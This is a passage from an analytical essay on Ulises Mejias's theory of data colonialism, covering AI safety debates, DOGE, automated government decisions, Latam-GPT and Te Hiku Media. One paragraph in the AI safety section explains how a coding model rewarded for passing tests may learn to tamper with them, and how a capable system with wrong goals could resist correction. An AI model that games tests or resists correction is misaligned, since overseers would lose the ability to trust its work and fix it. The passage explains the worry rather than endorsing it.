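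Still, the charge has some basis. Someone who thinks "lights-out" is possible and keeps building has accepted some risk of it. Altman's defence, as Metz describes it, is that AI will happen one way or another. If so, closing OpenAI would not remove the danger, and a careful developer might reduce it. But every developer can make this argument, and if they all keep building because of it, they help ensure that AI happens.

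Mejias and Couldry ask where Big Tech's power to determine what is "relevant, normal, acceptable or true" is heading, without trying to estimate the odds of catastrophe. This turns a question about dangerous systems into one about who may decide for everyone. Some experts might accept a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in return for enormous benefits. But the billions of people exposed to that risk would not have agreed to it, and a good outcome would not make the decision any more legitimate. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *What we don't talk about when we talk about AI* makes the related point that hopeful and fearful accounts of AI both cast its builders as the experts whom everyone else must consult.

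### A system can be dangerous whoever owns it

Mejias appears to have said very little about AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI, including loss of human control. In the LSE and İLKE interviews he does not discuss loss of control or alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals that people intend. The show notes to *The Threat of Data Colonialism*, an October 2024 episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us with both men, refer to an article by the host, Paris Marx, on why people should not trust the assessment of AI by Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who has warned that AI may escape human control. That is Marx's view, and it would be a mistake to attribute it to Mejias.

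Others have taken the colonial critique further. At a Brookings (2025) event, one speaker called the AI safety movement a "technological theology" that ignored present harms. Zhang and Lu (2026) apply the idea of data colonialism to AI alignment. They object to combining human preferences into a single target for AI systems, because historical inequalities shape both the preferences and the way developers represent them. Data work offers some support for this objection, since raters typically judge answers by guidelines that a company has written.

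None of this answers the central worry of AI safety researchers such as Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), who was still making his case when he appeared in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Developers train a model by strengthening whatever behaviour scores well, not by writing its goals line by line, so a coding model rewarded for passing tests may learn to tamper with them. A far more capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction, because correction would stop it from reaching that goal. This argument does not depend on who owns the developer, so a cooperative that licensed every book, paid its labellers well and elected its board could still build such a system.

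Ownership affects the danger, because owners decide how long to test a model and whether to shut it down, and a company racing its competitors has reasons to hurry. If alignment succeeded, Mejias's question would also become more urgent, because a powerful system that reliably does what its owner wants would give that owner more power over everyone else.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

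According to *Existential risk I don't get it*, the linguist Emily Bender calls AI doomsaying a distraction from real harms, including data theft and labour exploitation. Mejias also writes about both, so if she is right, AI safety campaigners may be damaging his cause even when they mean well.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Each treatment group read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact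 would be.

The existential headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses should have fallen. Mostly they did not:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
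| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect this large, and the adjustment accounts for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. The only sign of distraction is a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact, but its p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the fall did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

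*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a reply to the critics of existential risk, goes too far when it concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Her experiments with Gilardi measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines. They did not test the critics' other worry, which is about institutions with limited time and money. For example, a parliamentary committee that spends its only AI hearing on extinction can't spend it on the pay of data workers.

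AI safety campaigners also have a tactical reason to talk about the subjects Mejias writes about. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about nearer harms such as lost jobs.

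## State power, regional models and remedies, 2025 to 2026

Since early 2025 Mejias has written more about governments. On 20 January Donald Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team led in practice by Elon Musk, and within weeks its staff had access to the Treasury's payment system and to records at other agencies. In *Data colonialism comes home to the US*, Couldry and Mejias (2025) argued that "surveillance capitalism" could no longer explain what was happening. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center quotes their statement that "the point is not merely to make money by tracking what users do". According to another passage on the center's site, Musk's alliance with Trump might shock someone used to liberal capitalism, but "it makes absolute sense within colonial history".

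They were right that Zuboff's theory doesn't fit DOGE well. The theory explains why a company wants to predict what people will buy, but DOGE had nothing to sell. A government can use tax and benefit records to learn where someone lives and what she earns, and can act on them by stopping a payment or sending an officer. Brookings' *How tech powers immigration enforcement* describes DOGE's attempt to centralise such records. In March 2026 Jeramie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said the administration was pooling data for immigration enforcement that agencies had collected for other reasons.

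It is less clear what colonial history adds. LPE Project's *The right understands that all governance is data governance* explains DOGE as a bid for control over the information a modern state depends on, and that explanation requires no theory of colonialism. Governments also misused their own records long before Big Tech existed. In 1942 the US Census Bureau supplied neighbourhood-level figures that helped the army round up Japanese Americans.

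DOGE also destroyed data, so "data grab" describes only half of what it did. In February 2025 it cancelled about $900 million of education research contracts, many of them for collecting statistics. In *Governing by dismantling*, Ravn, N'Diaye and colleagues (2026) describe the "stifling" of public data infrastructure. Seizing and destroying data can go together, since a government may want files on individuals but have little use for statistics that let the public judge its record.

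The historian Quinn Slobodian objects more generally. In The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, he questions the habit of describing AI in terms of empire and colonialism, which he thinks distracts from ordinary capitalism. Couldry and Mejias (2026) replied on 1 December in *AI's Colonial Reckoning*. They now reduce colonialism to two principles: a drive to seize vast assets globally for the benefit of extractive elites, and a mindset that justifies the seizure. They agree with Slobodian that capitalism still orders the world, and say they are tracing the colonial continuities that led to its present stage. This leaves the two sides fairly close. The first principle also makes DOGE a poor example, because it requires a global seizure and DOGE took the records of one country's own residents.

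American health aid is a better example. ProPublica reported in July 2026, in a story republished on Techdirt's *digital sovereignty* page, that the United States had made lifesaving aid to African countries conditional on access to their citizens' health data. Uganda stood to lose more than a billion dollars for treating HIV, malaria and other diseases, and agreed on 10 December 2025. Frank Ssekamwa, a Ugandan lawyer, called the deal "the essence of digital colonialism". An outside power took the data, and people might have died if their government had refused. Neither is true when a company scrapes a forum. But that power was a state, and the theory of data colonialism was built mainly to explain companies.

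### Scraped archives and live capture

In his August 2026 interview with İLKE Vakfı, Mejias divides AI companies' data collection into two phases. First, the companies gathered what was already accessible, such as Wikipedia entries, social media posts and YouTube videos, and turned it into private property. Now, he says, they capture people's lives in real time, including their driving, health and what they do on computers and phones.

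Live capture involves monitoring people, which training on old novels does not, so it fits the original definition of data colonialism better than scraping does. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking users of its consumer chatbot to let it train on their conversations, with the setting on by default. But Mejias overstates how much AI depends on live capture. Developers also train models on mathematics problems and programming tasks that software can mark automatically, which doesn't require anyone's live data.

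Mejias also says that the data collected today can help companies interfere in elections, and can help control migrants and target civilians in war. This conflates training models with keeping records on individuals. A trained model retains very little about most individuals, whereas an immigration database is useful because it holds a named person's address, and it would be just as dangerous without chatbots.

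### The "artificial intelligence bureaucracy"

Mejias calls the new form of government an "artificial intelligence bureaucracy", in which software helps determine who may cross a border and who gets healthcare, benefits or a bank loan. Officials can then blame the machine for a bad decision. He says accuracy is not the priority in such systems, and that their real purpose is to produce "a sense of panic", the feeling that the state is watching and may act at any moment.

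American visa policy supports Mejias's argument about accuracy. Freedom House's *Trump's Immigration Crackdown Is Built on AI Surveillance* reports that State Department officials revealed in March 2025 that they would use AI to revoke the visas of foreigners who "appear to support" Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. According to Brookings, the department also planned to screen for "antisemitic activity" and terrorist sympathies without clearly defining either, so nobody can calculate an error rate for that screening.

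Australia's "Robodebt" scheme is an older example, involving welfare benefits. Between 2015 and 2019 it averaged people's annual income across the year, wrongly calculated that many had been overpaid, and raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 of them. The government's aim was to save money, and the panic was a by-product. The scheme used simple arithmetic rather than AI, but it shows that a government can run an inaccurate system for years when the people its errors harm have little power.

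Healthcare is more complicated. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that a widely used American program ranked patients for extra care by their predicted costs. It predicted costs quite well, but less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Better accuracy would not have fixed this, because the problem was the choice of what to predict. Lending fits the claim worst, because a bank loses its own money when it misjudges who will repay.

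The claim about panic is strongest for immigration enforcement. *AI, Surveillance and the Siege of Minneapolis* (Hendrix, 2026) describes how federal agents in Minnesota used facial recognition and other tools to carry out raids, intimidate whole communities and discourage people from watching the agents at work. Even there, an agency that wants to arrest a particular man needs his current address, but has far less reason to care whether he should have been on the list.

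### Latam-GPT

A region that objects to foreign companies' models could build its own. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) launched Latam-GPT on 10 February 2026, with material from universities, libraries, governments and civil society groups in several Latin American countries. According to AFP's *Latam-GPT* (2026), the model was trained on more than eight terabytes of data and cost $550,000, funded mainly by a regional development bank and CENIA itself. CENIA built the first version on Amazon's cloud and plans to use a supercomputer in northern Chile.

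Latam-GPT's makers have a reasonable case. In The World's *An AI that speaks the languages of Latin America*, Alexandra García, a project specialist at CENIA, said she had once asked a chatbot how Chileans eat sopaipillas, a fried pumpkin dough that they usually serve with mustard, chilli sauce or syrup. It gave her a recipe for fried bread with honey. She also said that CENIA used all its data with explicit permission and that people could know where it came from. Companies and public institutions can use the model for free. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) presents it as public infrastructure and reports that several Chilean municipalities were testing it to reduce school dropout.

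Mejias told The World that local data is not enough, because a project that copies existing economic and political arrangements will produce the same results. He also worried about the environmental impact of large models, and warned that regional projects might erase communities with little presence in the media or academia. CENIA's general manager partly conceded this last point, telling Brookings that representing the region's full diversity would probably take at least a decade.

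The best evidence for his objection is that Latam-GPT is an adapted version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. CENIA continued training the finished model on about 230 billion words (some 300 billion tokens) of regional text. Meta says it trained Llama 3.1 on over 15 trillion tokens, so the text that CENIA had permission to use makes up about 2 per cent of the model's training data. In the İLKE Vakfı interview, Mejias cites Llama as a case of a company taking books and articles without permission. Meta's licence requires anyone who distributes an adapted version to put "Llama" at the start of its name, which is why the makers' LatamGPT page lists the model as "Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0".

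CENIA released the model's parameters on 1 June 2026 without any test results, so the researcher Vladimir Araujo, who has published with CENIA's director, ran his own tests for *Local Knowledge at a Price*. He compared it with Llama and with two newer models less than half its size:

| Test, in per cent | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Academic reasoning in Spanish | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
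| School mathematics in Spanish | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| Latin American culture | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |

The extra training made the model worse at reasoning, probably because adjusting the parameters to fit new text can overwrite earlier learning. It improved local knowledge by only 1.9 points over Llama, Meta's model, on a test that the Latam-GPT project had written. Most of Latam-GPT's knowledge of the region therefore seems to have come from Llama. Araujo suggests that the regional text and the culture test may outlast the model, because any developer can use them. This is sensible advice for improving models' answers about regional culture, but Mejias would be unlikely to welcome a plan in which Latin America supplies free raw material to Google and Alibaba, which make Gemma and Qwen.

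Mejias told İLKE Vakfı that a model is not sovereign merely because it uses local data. It should be designed to bring the greatest social benefit, support egalitarian and democratic government, and end suffering and poverty. He also objects to models that replace workers, weaken students' thinking or need polluting data centres. A developer could check some of this by asking whether people consented to the use of the original training data as well as the additions, and whether the contributors can veto a use they dislike. Latam-GPT fails both checks. Anyone can download it, and AFP reports that a Chilean company plans to build customer service programs with it for airlines and retailers, which may well leave call-centre workers unemployed.

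An open model can't easily meet the second condition, because its makers lose control of it when they publish the parameters. Training from scratch would meet the first, but Chile is short of hardware. Nogales (2026) reports in *Chile lidera por cuarta vez el Índice Latinoamericano de IA* that the country leads Latin America's AI index but has only 2.1 per cent of the region's GPUs, the chips used to train models.

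### Te Hiku Media

Mejias and Couldry's own hopeful example in *Data Grab* is much smaller. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wanted software to transcribe te reo Māori, the Māori language. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to read sentences aloud, and in 10 days about 2,500 people recorded 310 hours of speech. The speakers knew what the recordings were for, and Te Hiku used them to train a speech-recognition model. Te Hiku describes itself as the data's guardian and does not claim to own it. Its licence allows others to use the recordings only for projects that benefit Māori. Te Hiku refused an American company's offer to pay for the recordings.

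Te Hiku meets the conditions that Latam-GPT fails fairly well. The speakers consented, and an organisation that answers to them can refuse requests. But it built a tool for one task, and its method would not produce a general chatbot. Each person gave about seven and a half minutes of speech, or roughly 1,100 words. At that rate, collecting as much text as Meta used for Llama 3.1 would take about 10 billion people, more than the world's population. A general model needs bulk permission from publishers and libraries, and a newspaper that licenses its archive does not ask the people it wrote about. Mejias could accept this and conclude that the world should have more small models and fewer general ones. That position would be coherent, but it would mean giving up a great deal that people now use.

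### Within, against and beyond the system

Mejias wants people to work within the system through institutional politics, against it through activism, and beyond it by creating their own solutions. Te Hiku, an example of working beyond the system, is the most specific of his remedies because it has a named institution and a written rule. The February 2025 essay's call for grassroots resistance to DOGE is an example of working against the system. The call has a clear target, which the protesters who picketed Tesla showrooms that spring shared, but it includes no proposal for what should replace DOGE.

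Working within the system means pressing governments for laws. The European Union has the most developed ones, but the theory of data colonialism implies that they do not go far enough. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets companies collect personal data under certain conditions, and consent is only one of the legal grounds it allows. In May 2025 Meta began training AI on European adults' public posts, citing another of these grounds, its "legitimate interests", and a German court refused to stop it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. This may help a writer find out that a company used her work, but it gives her no new right to refuse.

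The GDPR and the AI Act are better suited to the AI bureaucracy. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effects, so "the AI made the decision" is generally a poor excuse in Europe. The AI Act requires accuracy and human oversight in many systems that governments use to control borders and administer benefits. Both laws have exceptions, and enforcement may be weak, but they address the problem more directly than anything Mejias proposes in the interview.

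Arun thinks Mejias and Couldry are too optimistic about law. They mostly discuss it as a restraint on companies, through data protection or workers' lawsuits, but it also enables extraction. Contract and trade secret law let a company keep exclusive control of the data it has gathered. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other companies spent more than $200 million to pass California's Proposition 22, which lets them treat drivers as independent contractors without the protections employees have. The advice to "work within the system" is therefore incomplete, since people campaigning for new rules may first have to get existing ones repealed.

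She also argues that local movements will struggle unless they form alliances across borders. A city can ban facial recognition, for example, but the company that makes it can still sell it to another city or country.

### Sovereignty and non-alignment

Mejias is sceptical of digital sovereignty, the national control over data and technology that many governments see as the answer. He told İLKE Vakfı that sovereignty is "a Western construct" and implies an absolute autonomy no country can have, because none can produce all its own technology. He also doubts that national control would change what the technology is for, and criticises Gulf states for building huge data centres and adopting Western companies' ideas of progress. He rejects public ownership of Google or Meta because he thinks the companies would carry on as before.

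That is too strong, because a public owner could order Meta to stop targeting advertisements. But Mejias could make a better argument by citing DOGE. The Treasury and the tax authorities are already public bodies, and public ownership did not stop the government from using people's records against them. Mejias prefers "public governance" of technology, which presumably means that the people affected would have a say no matter who owns it. He does not name a body that would do the governing or say how it could overrule a company or a minister.

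National sovereignty has also achieved more than Mejias allows. According to the ProPublica story on Techdirt, officials in Zambia, Zimbabwe and Ghana rejected the first American demands for health data. They could do so because they spoke for states. Te Hiku also belongs to a movement that calls its goal Māori data sovereignty. Both cases are consistent with Mejias's claim that sovereignty alone is not enough, but they suggest that sovereignty is a more useful starting point than the phrase "a Western construct" implies.

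His alternative is a Non-Aligned Technologies Movement, which he proposed in a September 2020 op-ed listed by the University of Melbourne. It is modelled on the Cold War movement of countries that refused to side with Washington or Moscow, and today's equivalents would avoid depending on American or Chinese technology. *Re-networking digital infrastructure* (Ortiz Freuler, 2025) describes an existing network with a similar name as a research collective with two strands. One studies how governments of poorer countries can regain power over their data and infrastructure, and the other looks to unions, cooperatives and civil society groups. The first strand relies on the national sovereignty that Mejias distrusts.

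The movement is the obvious answer to Arun's point about borders, but it has no treaty or agreed rules. Health data would be a good place to start. Uganda negotiated alone and gave in, and the three governments that objected did so separately. If African states agreed on minimum terms for sharing patients' records and promised not to sign anything weaker, the United States would find it harder to win concessions from them one at a time.
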